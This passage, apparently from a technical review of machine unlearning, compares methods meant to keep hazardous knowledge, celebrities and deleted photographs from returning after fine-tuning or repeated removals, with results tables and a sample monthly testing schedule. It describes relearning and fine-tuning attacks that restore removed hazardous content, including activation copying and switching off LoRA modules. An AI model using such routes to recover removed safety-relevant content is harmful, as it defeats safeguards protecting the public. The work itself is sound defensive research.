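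$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_A\big[\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}(A(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}(\theta).$$

The first term averages over many simulated updates, and it is low when the removed content is still missing after them. The second is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The problem has two levels because each evaluation of the first term requires a short training run.

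The hard part is working out which change to $\theta$ will improve $A(\theta)$. That depends on the matrix $\partial A/\partial\theta$, which describes how much of a small weight change remains after the update. For one training step of size $\eta$, the matrix is $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. For many steps, it is a product of such matrices, like the filter in the previous section. A program that computes this matrix well can choose an edit that later training won't undo.

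TAR, a method designed to withstand hostile fine-tuning (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*), replaces this matrix with the identity. That saves a lot of memory but amounts to assuming that the whole edit survives. If some of the edit is lost, this shows up only indirectly, in how badly the fine-tuned copies score.

TAR starts from a model that a simpler method has already unlearned, then trains it for 750 outer steps, each with simulated attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps. For $\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded high entropy, meaning that the model spreads its next-word probabilities widely. With this loss, the resistance eventually held for the whole simulated attack. The more obvious choice, the negative of the attacker's loss, worked badly because the model learned to make the loss explode during the attacker's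 first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

They tested TAR on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. These are average accuracies in percent, and guessing gives 25%.

| Subject removed | Method | General knowledge at release | Removed subject, release → after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3 | 70.5 → 70.5 |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 → 64.9 |
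| Biology | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 → 35.2 |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2 | 47.8 → 47.8 |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 → 46.0 |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 → 27.1 |
| Computer security | None | 68.2 | 46.4 → 46.4 |
| Computer security | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 → 42.2 |
| Computer security | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 → 28.6 |

TAR does very well on these averages, but it also lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. For the biology model, that is about 30% of the original model's score above the guessing level. Some of TAR's resistance may come from this damage.

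TAR's protection also failed in some cases that don't show up in the averages. Training at some learning rates that the rehearsal had not covered overcame it, as did the LoRA training, harmless biology text and reruns with other seeds described earlier. On image classifiers, TAR added no benefit. Tamirisa and colleagues show that adding a missed attack to the rehearsal can repair that weakness. But a developer can only add attacks that somebody has thought of, and a user's harmless update may not resemble any of them.

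### Rehearsal for image generators

*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) adds a simulated update to existing methods such as ESD and UCE. The update trains a copy of the model on a sample of the forget set. An extra loss term is lower when the updated copy still draws the removed concept badly, and also when the update has damaged concepts that the model was meant to keep. The aim is for related knowledge to "self-destruct" when somebody tries to restore the removed content.

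For one simulated step of size $\tau$, the extra loss is approximately

$$-\mathcal L_F+\tau\lVert g_F\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,(g_F\cdot g_R).$$

Here $\mathcal L_F$ is the loss on pictures of the removed concept, $g_F$ is its gradient, $g_R$ is the gradient from retained pictures and $\zeta$ sets the weight given to the damage. Lowering the middle term flattens the slope, so relearning starts slowly. Lowering the last term pushes the two gradients in opposing directions, so a training step that moves the model towards nudity also moves it away from, say, ordinary pictures of women.

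The product $g_F\cdot g_R$ is the same in either order, so if a step on nude pictures damages the retained concepts, a step on similar retained pictures should further weaken the model's ability to generate nudity. That would make the method useful against harmless updates too, although its designers had deliberate ones in mind. They measured the product during unlearning in one layer of a UCE-edited model, where it fell on average but fluctuated a great deal.

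The researchers removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six variants of four methods, then fine-tuned each model for 300 steps on either harmless or nude pictures. The original model produced nudity for 97.2% of the test prompts. The averages in the last two rows come from the published scores.

| Method | Rehearsal | Release | After harmless pictures | After nude pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
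| ESD, weak setting | No | 6.3 | 14.8 | 53.5 |
| ESD, weak setting | Yes | 0 | 4.2 | 38.0 |
| SDD | No | 1.4 | 18.3 | 53.5 |
| SDD | Yes | 0 | 7.8 | 35.2 |
| UCE | No | 16.9 | 26.8 | 57.8 |
| UCE | Yes | 1.4 | 4.2 | 43.0 |
| All six variants | No | 6.6 | 14.8 | 47.2 |
| All six variants | Yes | 0.9 | 5.0 | 32.3 |

Rehearsal halved the average rise after harmless training, from 8.2 points to 4.1. But more than half of its final advantage was already present at release, because the extra training also made the initial removal more thorough. The scores are all multiples of 1/142, so 4.2% is probably six pictures. Rehearsal only slows the return of removed content under deliberate retraining, and about a third of the pictures showed nudity after 300 steps.

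Image quality stayed about the same. On FID, a standard measure where lower is better, UCE went from 17.6 to 19.2 and one version of ESD improved from 21.4 to 18.5. The self-destruction can partly reverse. In one example, the prompt "woman" gave a picture with no human features after a single harmful training step, but poor, recognisable pictures returned within 12 steps. The published examples show normal pictures after training on the harmless set. It's less clear whether training on swimwear or medical photographs would set off the damage, since these may be close enough to the removed concept.

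ResAlign, by Li and colleagues, addresses harmless fine-tuning directly. Let $\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}$ be low when the model is bad at drawing unsafe pictures, and let $\mathcal R$ measure how far its other outputs have drifted. The objective then rearranges to

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{harm}}(A(\theta))+\alpha\,\mathcal R(\theta).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls how much weight the method gives to the model at release relative to the model after an update. It has to stay below 1, because above 1 the first term would reward the method for making the released model more harmful.

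Computing $\partial A/\partial\theta$ exactly would mean storing the whole simulated training run. ResAlign instead treats the fine-tuned model as the best fit to the new data that stays near the starting point, or the minimum over $\theta'$ of

$$\mathcal L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2.$$

The matrix then becomes $(I+\gamma H)^{-1}$, which shrinks the directions that the new data corrects most strongly, much as the true filter does. The program needs only the final fine-tuned weights and a series of Hessian-vector products, which take fairly little compute. With $\gamma$ set to 1, as in the paper, the series is guaranteed to converge only if every eigenvalue of $H$ is below 1 in absolute value. A large network may well violate this condition, so the result is best treated as a rough estimate.

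ResAlign also varies the simulated datasets, fine-tuning methods and settings, which should make it less dependent on one kind of update than TAR is. Li and colleagues report that it kept models safer after fine-tuning than earlier methods did, across many datasets and configurations, with little loss in ordinary picture quality. It also remained effective when some harmful pictures were mixed into the later data. Of the methods for image generators, it best fits the problem of benign relearning. However, its approximation assumes a short update that leaves the weights near where they started. It was also designed for safety, so these results provide little evidence about removing a celebrity or an artist's style.

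A different approach for image generators gives the model something to learn in place of the removed content. *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) calls this unlearning by memorization. The paper presents a relearning attack that reverses leading fine-tuning-based methods, and reports that its own method resists the attack better and preserves more picture quality. The deer that Chang and colleagues relabelled as airplanes also did not return, and that model too had learned a definite replacement. It is too early to say that learning a replacement made both removals last.

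### Flattening the area around the model

Rehearsal needs examples of later training. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) does without them and prepares for any small weight change, including the worst one. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to unlearning as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta).$$

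The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the content is gone, and $\ell_r$ is low when the model keeps its other abilities. The inner problem is to find the change $\delta$, of length at most $\rho$, that brings back the most content. The outer problem is to find weights at which even this change brings back little.

Nobody has to solve the inner problem by trial and error. Over a short distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, so the worst change goes directly uphill:

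$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla\ell_f(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \ell_f(\theta+\delta^*)\approx\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\rVert_2.$$

SAM penalizes the steepness of the forget loss, which takes roughly one extra gradient calculation per step. This penalty resembles the middle term in meta-unlearning, which also flattens a slope.

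Fan and colleagues started from a model that had unlearned hazardous biology with NPO but returned to its old answers after one epoch of training on as few as 20 of the forgotten samples. They report that SAM consistently improved resistance to relearning hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. Other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights from different points in training, also helped. The smoother models also resisted prompts designed to extract the removed content.

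Xiao and colleagues had less success when they tried it with several base methods under Deeb and Roger's held-out test. One of these methods is MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of a model's MLP blocks as different as possible from the original outputs. Those blocks seem to store much of the model's factual knowledge. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent.

| Base method | Computer security: alone → with SAM | Biology: alone → with SAM |
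|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1 → 57.7 | 66.7 → 61.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.5 | 49.8 → 49.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 47.4 | 58.8 → 48.5 |

The original model scored 57.6% and 64.0%, so SAM had almost no effect on RMU and helped NPO only on biology. SAM improved MLP Breaking more clearly, though its biology result is more reliable than its computer security result. All five published figures for MLP Breaking with SAM on computer security are identical to those for a separate collection of historical dates, presumably because one set was copied by mistake.

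Different tuning may explain part of the disagreement between the two teams. A more basic limit is that SAM flattens the loss only within a small distance $\rho$ of the released model, and 500 steps of fine-tuning can easily move the weights farther than that.

*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a real fine-tuning task. The method penalises how strongly that task would change the unlearned weights. In tests on hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text, using a single task gave some protection against fine-tuning on others. This is closer than SAM to how ordinary users fine-tune language models, because the later training doesn't target the removed content.

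### Editing where training pulls weakly

Xiao and colleagues looked for the directions in Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations along which later training most easily reverses an edit. They ran the forget set through the model and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activations varied most. A few directions accounted for nearly all the variation. Ordinary unlearning mostly changed the activations along these directions, and relearning often undid more than 90% of that change.

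Their theory gives the share of the change that relearning undoes along direction $k$ as approximately

$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance in that direction, $T$ the number of relearning steps and $c$ a constant. Suppose an update undoes 99% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variance, the same update would undo only about 4.5%.

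Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions before it calculates the forget loss. If $v_1,\dots,v_K$ are those directions and $h$ is an activation, the loss uses

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k.$$

It also removes the average activation, which all the texts share. The best results came from combining MCU with MLP Breaking and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an older technique by Sondej and Yang that removes the dominant directions from the gradient. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out facts after retraining.

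| Facts removed | Original model | MLP Breaking | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Historical dates | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

Unlike TAR, this combination causes almost no loss of ability: general knowledge was 65.1% in the original model and between 63.8% and 64.7% in the final column. CIR accounts for most of the gain on the two hazardous subjects, and MCU adds 3 to 6 points. The biology score ends barely above guessing, the strongest result for any editing method on this test. Adding MCU also reduced the rise after retraining in two other models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

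The researchers then tested an attack in which someone with the original model trains the unlearned one to copy its activations. This raised the computer-security score from 25.2% to 58.6% after gradient ascent, but only from 25.8% to 28.7% with CIR and MCU, which is good evidence that their resistance doesn't depend on one style of retraining.

When the researchers left the average activation in place, the biology score after retraining was 35.4%, worse than CIR without MCU. Leaving it in place made little difference on computer security, where every version of the projection ended between 31% and 32%.

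The formula also predicts a delay more than permanent removal. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, half the change comes back after a hundred times as many steps, which a determined user could run. But Xiao and colleagues also argue that gradients in the minor directions cancel across a batch of examples and never rebuild the content reliably.

Ordinary updates could also weaken the edit, because a direction is minor only with respect to the forget set. Legal contracts or recipes might vary strongly in a direction that biology text hardly uses, and training on them could then affect the edit. UCE's durability may depend on the training data in this way, since it mostly survives harmless updates but does poorly under deliberate training. Xiao and colleagues retrain on forgotten material in all their tests, so someone still needs to test harmless updates.

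### Removing content in overlapping stages

Qian and colleagues designed Layered Unlearning, which removes group A of the forget set first, then A and B, then all three groups. At each stage the model has to tell the removed groups from the retained ones, so it can't suppress the whole forget set with a single mechanism.

In a toy classifier, retraining on B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from almost zero to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it to only 30%. Retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%, so the protection works in only one direction.

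The gains on a language model are smaller. Qian and colleagues applied the method to hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B, with RMU and with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. The table shows averages of their published scores, in percent, for retraining on one group and testing each of the others.

| Base method | Retraining on questions: ordinary → layered | Retraining on plain text: ordinary → layered |
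|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5 → 38.5 | 47.3 → 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 50.8 → 41.8 | 50.5 → 41.7 |

With RMU, the layers mostly shift protection from one group to another. Group A's score after retraining on questions from C drops from 43% to 26%, about the guessing level, but retraining on A or B restores more of group C than it does without the layers. When the retraining uses plain text, the average benefit almost disappears. SimNPO gains about 9 points with either questions or plain text, so on these figures the layers work better with SimNPO, although the researchers describe its improvement as the weaker one.

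A developer who uses the method should put the most sensitive content in the first group. The method requires a full round of unlearning for every group, with settings to tune each time. The number of pairs that the model must tell apart also grows quickly, from 3 with three groups to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues didn't test harmless fine-tuning, but they suspect that the layers would make related data no more dangerous than unrelated data.

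### Starting from other weights

All these methods edit weights that once held the content, so some of it may remain. Distillation avoids this by training a second model, the student, from fresh weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. Even if the unlearned model only suppresses a fact, the student has little chance to learn it, because the fact doesn't appear in those outputs. The suppression must be complete, though, since traces of the fact in the output probabilities could still pass to the student.

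In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start the student from the unlearned model's weights mixed with random noise. More noise destroys more of the old knowledge but lengthens the training needed to repair the student, so a developer can choose how much extra training to accept for more protection. In their experiments on small language models, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing that retraining took.

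Distillation saves compute only compared with full retraining. Scaling down the figure given earlier for Llama 2 70B suggests that training the 7B version takes about 170,000 GPU-hours. Distilling it with 60% of that compute would take about 100,000 GPU-hours, if the percentage carries over to larger models. Editing a model of that size typically takes minutes or hours on one graphics card. TAR is more demanding because its 750 outer steps contain a total of 48,000 inner steps if it samples one attack per outer step, and proportionally more if it samples several, although its developers found a shortcut that reduces this.

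Filtering the content out before pretraining gives the most lasting result. If the filter catches everything, the model is the retrained reference and has no removed content to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, compared with 500 steps in TAR's standard attacks. The filtering caused no visible loss of other abilities.

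Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training, so it is inexpensive for a developer who is about to train a model anyway. Applying it to a finished model means retraining from scratch. Developers also can't filter for deletion requests that arrive after training, and a broad concept such as Spiderman is hard to filter because it is hard to list everything related to it. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

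### Why a high release score is not enough

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop only repairs damage to retained knowledge and does not rehearse later training. The outer loop then takes a small forgetting step, which raises the entropy of the model's answers up to a set level. All the changes go into LoRA modules. The method needs little compute, taking between 13 minutes and about two and a quarter hours on one graphics card, depending on the benchmark.

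BLADE did very well at release. On TOFU, the researchers combined the model's general usefulness, the probability it assigned to the removed answers and its word overlap with those answers into one score between 0 and 1. With 1% of the questions removed from a small Llama model, BLADE scored 0.808, and PDU, the best of the older methods, scored 0.690. BLADE also resisted paraphrased questions and trick prompts better than most of its rivals.

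The retrained reference scored only 0.655. It gave the removed answers an average probability of 0.166, because some are easy to guess, whereas BLADE gave them 0.002. The composite rewards the overshoot described earlier, where a method pushes this probability below the level of a model that never saw the content, so true removal would rank behind BLADE.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for one epoch. BLADE's score fell by 69% on average and PDU's by 61%. Applied to the average release scores, these falls leave roughly 0.26 for BLADE and 0.30 for PDU, which would reverse their order. The test retaught the content it measured, so some of the fall is ordinary learning, and the retrained reference didn't receive the same epoch for comparison. Each setting was also run only once. The researchers still accept the fall as a weakness, and suspect that their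 method stops as soon as the content no longer shows, leaving no safety margin.

Publishing BLADE's LoRA modules as a separate add-on carries a more immediate risk. The researchers point out that switching the modules off leaves the original model intact, so a user could reverse the removal without any training.

### Matching the method to the situation

The choice depends mostly on who controls the later training. A developer who knows the next update can rehearse it, which makes the problem much easier. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model doesn't know what data they will bring, but it can inspect that data and test the result before anyone uses it. Once the weights are public, the company can do neither. In every case, the method still has to pass the update test on the specific model, because several of these methods did worse when people other than their developers tested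 them.

| Situation | What to try first | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private image generator, known updates | ResAlign or meta-unlearning, rehearsed on the planned data | Moderate. The tests included harmless updates, but mostly concerned unsafe content |
| Private language model, known updates | Invariance-based unlearning, with the planned task as its example | Limited. The results come mainly from the method's own developers |
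| Fine-tuning service for images | ResAlign, with a wide mix of simulated updates | Moderate for short harmless updates, weaker for long ones |
| Fine-tuning service for text | MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | Good against retraining on related facts, but untested on harmless customer data |
| Open weights, model not yet trained | Filtering the pretraining data | The strongest available, though it can't stop a user from supplying the content |
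| Open weights, finished model, large budget | Distillation into partly randomised weights | Promising, but mostly from small models |
| Open weights, finished model, small budget | CIR and MCU for text or ResAlign for images, as a delay only | Weak for permanent removal, since a determined user can keep training |

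## Keeping content removed through repeated updates and removal requests

A model in use for a year may go through a dozen updates. Some add new material, others remove more content, and each starts from weights that earlier updates have changed. Suppose every update preserves 90% of an unlearning edit along the direction that blocks the content. After ten updates, $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the edit remains. The model's outputs might not change for the first few months, because the weakened edit still blocks the content. The content then returns after an update that was no riskier than the one before it.

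Even if the damage didn't add up like this, each update would be another chance for the content to return. If each of ten updates had an independent 5% chance of restoring it, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. Passing the test after one update is therefore only weak evidence that the content will still be gone after the tenth.

### Removals that undo earlier removals

Removing content also changes the model's weights, so one person's deletion request can bring back content previously removed at someone else's request. In *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They deleted 300 photographs, one after another, from a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. They counted a photograph as forgotten if a copy-detection score comparing it with the model's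 attempt to recover it stayed below 0.7.

These are the results of one run with a method called SISS. Almost every photograph passed the test right after its own deletion.

| Deletions so far | Had returned at some point | Back at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 |
| 100 | 9 of 100 | 4 |
| 200 | 27 of 200 | 11 |
| 300 | 70 of 298 | 29 |

The other 41 photographs had come back and then disappeared again, so testing only the last model would have missed more than half of the returns. A company that released each version would have published those photographs. The four other existing methods did worse, with 65% to 81% of the photographs returning at some point. The rates also depend heavily on which photographs the researchers delete. When they tested SISS on three different sets of 200, 5.5%, 20.5% and 14.5% of the photographs were back at the end.

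More photographs returned when each one was deleted more thoroughly. Extra training steps lowered the average score right after deletion from 0.28 to 0.07, but 31% of the photographs were back after 300 deletions, compared with 9.7% without the extra steps. Perhaps the stronger edits disturbed the earlier ones more. Kim and colleagues' method, LASTING, searches for the slightly altered version of a photograph that the model can still reconstruct most easily, and unlearns that version instead. It reduced the number of returns from 70 to 21, and seven photographs were back at the end, but it took 16 minutes per photograph, compared with about four for SISS.

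### Combining removals without conflicts

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, blame returns of this kind on removals that pull the same weights in opposite directions. Their method never edits an already edited model. For each request, it fine-tunes a copy of the original model on the content to be removed, records how far each weight moved, and reverses the sign:

$$\tau_t=-(\theta_t-\theta_O).$$

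Adding $\tau_t$ to the original weights $\theta_O$ should move the model away from that content. CATA sets the smallest changes to zero, then combines the vectors from all requests so far, one weight at a time. Suppose three requests would change a weight by −0.4, −0.3 and +0.2. The total is negative, so CATA discards the +0.2 and averages the other two, which gives −0.35. A plain average would give −0.17, making the first two removals much weaker. With CATA, the third removal has no effect on this weight and depends on changes to other weights. The new model's weights are the original weights plus 0.7 times the combined vector.

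Lin and colleagues removed five ImageNet classes from CLIP, one after another. The original model recognised 64% of tailed frogs. With plain averaging, that accuracy fell to 0% after the class was removed, then rose to 16% by the fifth removal. With CATA it stayed at 0%, and no removed class ended above 2%. Accuracy on the retained classes dropped from 59.4% to 54.3%. In a run of ten removals, the removed classes ended between 0% and 6%.

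It is hard to tell how much of this comes from avoiding conflicts, because the comparison also varies the strength of the edit. If only one of five requests changes a weight, plain averaging keeps a fifth of that change, while CATA keeps all of it. Scaling the plain average up to the same length as CATA's edit would separate the effect of edit strength from that of avoiding conflicts.

CATA performed worse with a larger CLIP model and the CIFAR-100 classes. Accuracy on "bed" fell from 90% to 0% when that class was removed, rose to 26% after the next removal, stayed near 25% for two more, and ended at 4%. The paper's summary measure compares a class's accuracy just after its removal only with its final accuracy, so it shows a change of 4 points and misses the rise in between. Accuracy on retained classes fell from 74.9% to 50.6%, a large loss for five removals. The experiments also included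 no new learning between removals, and the published method has no step for it.

### Returned content and damaged content

A sequence of updates can undo earlier unlearning or reduce the model's general ability, and these two failures need separate scores. *ICCU* (2026) requires that a new removal request cause neither. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) further divides the second score, separating retained concepts that resemble the removed ones, such as other art styles, from unrelated concepts.

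A damaged model can appear to have regained removed content. In Lin and colleagues' ImageNet test, a method called LIP removed tailed frogs completely, but four removals later the model labelled 74% of tailed frog pictures correctly. Its accuracy over all 1,000 classes was 0.09%, which is about what a model would score if it labelled most pictures as tailed frogs, so it probably hadn't regained a useful ability to recognise them.

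In *An Unlearning Framework for Continual Learning*, Adhikari, Kumaravelu and Srijith (2025) split 200 image classes into 20 tasks and had classifiers learn some tasks and unlearn others in one randomly ordered sequence. After the images for one unlearned task were permanently gone from the training data, accuracy on that task still recovered when the models learned similar tasks. This happened with every existing method they plotted except SCRUB, whose model had collapsed.

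They propose one measure for each problem. If $a$ is accuracy on a task, then

$$\text{spill}=\sum_{\text{other tasks}}|a_{\text{before a removal}}-a_{\text{after it}}|,\qquad \text{relapse}=|a_{\text{just after removal}}-a_{\text{end}}|.$$

Because relapse uses absolute values, it counts further falls in accuracy as well as recoveries. On one dataset, Bad Teacher has an average relapse of 30.5 points, although accuracy on its removed tasks ended at 10.2%, about the level of guessing. A rise can't be larger than the score it ends at, so at least 20 of those points must come from further falls in accuracy. Spill also includes tasks the model has already unlearned, so it mixes returned content with damage to retained content. Reporting signed changes separately for removed and retained content would avoid both problems.

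Their own method, UnCLe, uses a second network to generate a separate set of classifier weights for each task. To remove a task, UnCLe trains that network to produce noise instead of the task's weights, which requires none of the task's data. On CIFAR-100, its final accuracy was 10.0% on removed tasks, the same as guessing, and 62.7% on retained tasks. SalUn's accuracy was slightly higher on retained tasks, at 66.6%, but was still 44.9% on removed ones. UnCLe can't remove a single class within a task, and it isn't obvious how to divide a chatbot's knowledge into tasks.

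### A hundred concepts, one at a time

UCE kept 100 celebrities out of Stable Diffusion when it removed them in a single edit. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used UCE to remove 100 celebrities one at a time, and the model could no longer draw any recognisable celebrity. Their method, CEASE, is designed to stop interference from building up across edits.

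In methods of UCE's kind, each single-concept edit to a weight matrix has the form $\alpha_i\beta_i^{\top}$, where $\beta_i$ determines how strongly a word vector $c$ sets off the edit and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. The squared size of the total change is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i\alpha_i(\beta_i\cdot c)\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i(\beta_i\cdot c)^2\lVert\alpha_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}(\beta_i\cdot c)(\alpha_i\cdot\alpha_j)(\beta_j\cdot c).$$

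With 100 edits, the first sum has 100 terms and the second has 9,900. If the edits push in similar directions, the second sum soon dominates, even for words unrelated to the removed concepts.

CEASE adds two constraints to an existing method called SPEED. Every celebrity edit redirects a name to the word "person", so edits can pile up on that word. The first constraint forces each edit to leave the output for "person" unchanged. The second finds the main output directions $U$ of all past edits combined and, if those edits already affect the new target noticeably, removes these directions from the new edit:

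$$\Delta_i\leftarrow(I-UU^{\top})\,\Delta_i.$$

The table shows results after 100 removals from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The first two columns give the percentage of pictures in which a vision-language model named the right celebrity. The last column gives FID, which here measures how far the model's pictures for unrelated prompts are from the original model's.

| Method | Removed celebrities | Retained celebrities | FID |
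|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 |
| UCE | 0 | 0 | 241.4 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 61.5 |
| CA | 0 | 0 | 50.7 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |

CEASE preserves the model far better than its rivals, which failed mostly because they damaged it. Its removal is slightly weaker, leaving 3.5% of the removed celebrities recognisable, compared with 0.3% for SPEED without the two constraints. The published scores come from the end of the sequence, so they can't show whether those celebrities were never fully removed or came back later.

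CEASE did much less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it left 34.2% of removed celebrities recognisable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED. SPEED also preserved slightly more of the celebrities meant to be kept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only the Stable Diffusion family, only edits with an exact algebraic solution, and at most 100 edits. They also taught the model nothing new between removals, whereas most real models will keep learning between them.

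### What a developer can do during an update

The robust removal methods in the previous section are applied before the later training starts. Whoever runs that training can also protect the removal during training.

A developer can try to keep content removed during an update by mixing removal examples into the new data and minimising $\mathcal L_{\text{new}}+\mu\,\mathcal L_{\text{forget}}$, where $\mu$ sets the weight of the removal loss. NPO seems well suited to this because its gradient on the removed text grows again if the update makes that text more likely. The model may only relearn to suppress the content on the same few prompts, so the developer should test it with others.

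Developers often protect old abilities by training the updated model to copy its predecessor's outputs. If the predecessor still has the removed content, copying its outputs can reintroduce that content. To prevent this in a classifier, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, set the probability of every deleted class to zero in all later training targets. They point out that the relative probabilities the predecessor assigns to the remaining classes still reflect the deleted data. Zeroing deleted classes also has no effect when the deleted pictures belong to a class that stays.

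Another option is to keep updates away from protected directions. If $x$ is the vector for a removed name, replacing an update $\Delta W$ with

$$\Delta W\Big(I-\frac{xx^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\Big)$$

leaves that matrix's response to the name exactly as it was. Liu, Simsar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation*, tested a related idea while teaching Stable Diffusion 1.5 101 concepts in a row. Ordinary LoRA training lost 0.037 on a similarity scale where new concepts score about 0.64, and the projected updates lost almost nothing. But LoRA with one of its two matrices frozen at random values did equally well on forgetting, so the careful choice of directions may not have been what protected the concepts. The experiment also protected things the model had learned. Protecting a removal is harder, because the content can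 return through a different prompt or another layer.

The simplest measure is to repeat the unlearning after each update. With CEASE, which takes 13 seconds per concept, 100 removals would take about 22 minutes. Repeating 300 single-photograph deletions would take more than 21 hours with SISS and more than 80 hours with LASTING. But each repeat is another update, and the SISS results suggest that extra unlearning can revive other deleted content, so it makes sense to repeat only the removals that failed and then retest every removal.

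The order of training and removal also matters. In *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026), the model learns its new task before it processes deletions, so no new training comes between the removal and the release. The system also adds random noise to the published copy to obtain a formal guarantee.

### Keeping the deleted data in order to test

The most obvious way for a company to check that a woman's photographs are still gone from a model is to compare the model's output with the photographs it promised to delete. Repeating the removal usually requires them too. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) assumes that data deleted in one round is unavailable in the next, which is realistic for privacy requests but rules out many methods. UnCLe can remove a task without its data, but checking the result still requires test pictures.

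CATA has a less visible form of the same problem because it stores the original model, which still contains everything anyone has asked to remove. It also stores a vector for each request, and reversing a vector's sign points the model back towards the removed content. Someone who gained access to this stored data could undo every removal at once.

A company can reduce the risk by keeping less test material. A few questions may be enough to test for a biography, and a copy-detection test can use a numerical fingerprint instead of a photograph, unless it needs the picture itself as a starting point. But a fingerprint that can match someone's photograph is still information about that person. The company could also ask the person for permission to keep a small sealed test set, or have an outside auditor hold it. For cartoon characters and hazardous knowledge, the test material isn't about a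 private individual, so the problem is mostly one of security and copyright.

### A monthly release schedule

Suppose a company has removed three actors, a singer and a cartoon character from its image generator, and releases an update every month. For each update, it first does the new training, then makes any new removals in a single batch, and then runs the test on the exact weights it plans to release.

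For each removed concept, it generates 3,000 pictures from varied prompts, 15,000 in all. It also scores similar concepts that the model should still draw, unrelated prompts and general picture quality. It compares every result with the first release after the removal. Comparing only with last month would miss a slow rise in removed content, since each monthly change might be too small to notice.

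The trigger for repeating a removal has to allow for the detector's mistakes. If the detector wrongly flags one picture in 1,000, it will flag about three in each monthly batch of 3,000 even when the content is gone. With a trigger of nine flagged pictures, only 0.4% of these batches would cause a false alarm, or about one every four years across five concepts. If the concept appeared in 0.5% of pictures, the detector would flag about 18, and this trigger would detect the return 99% of the time. A smaller but lasting rise is easier to detect in three months of combined results, where 18 flagged pictures out of 9,000 would be a suitable trigger.

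When a batch reaches the trigger, the company holds the release and someone checks the flagged pictures. If they show the concept, the company repeats that removal and reruns the whole test, including the four other concepts. If a second attempt fails, it can release last month's model again and look for the data that brought the concept back. For legal or safety removals, a single confirmed picture might be enough to hold the release.

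If the company removes one more concept each month, the twelfth release has 17 to test. The number of concept tests over the year is

$$12\times5+(1+2+\dots+12)=138,$$

compared with 60 if the list doesn't grow. That is 414,000 pictures, and at one picture per second the twelfth test alone takes 14 hours on one graphics card. More tests also mean more false alarms, so the trigger needs to rise a little as the list grows.

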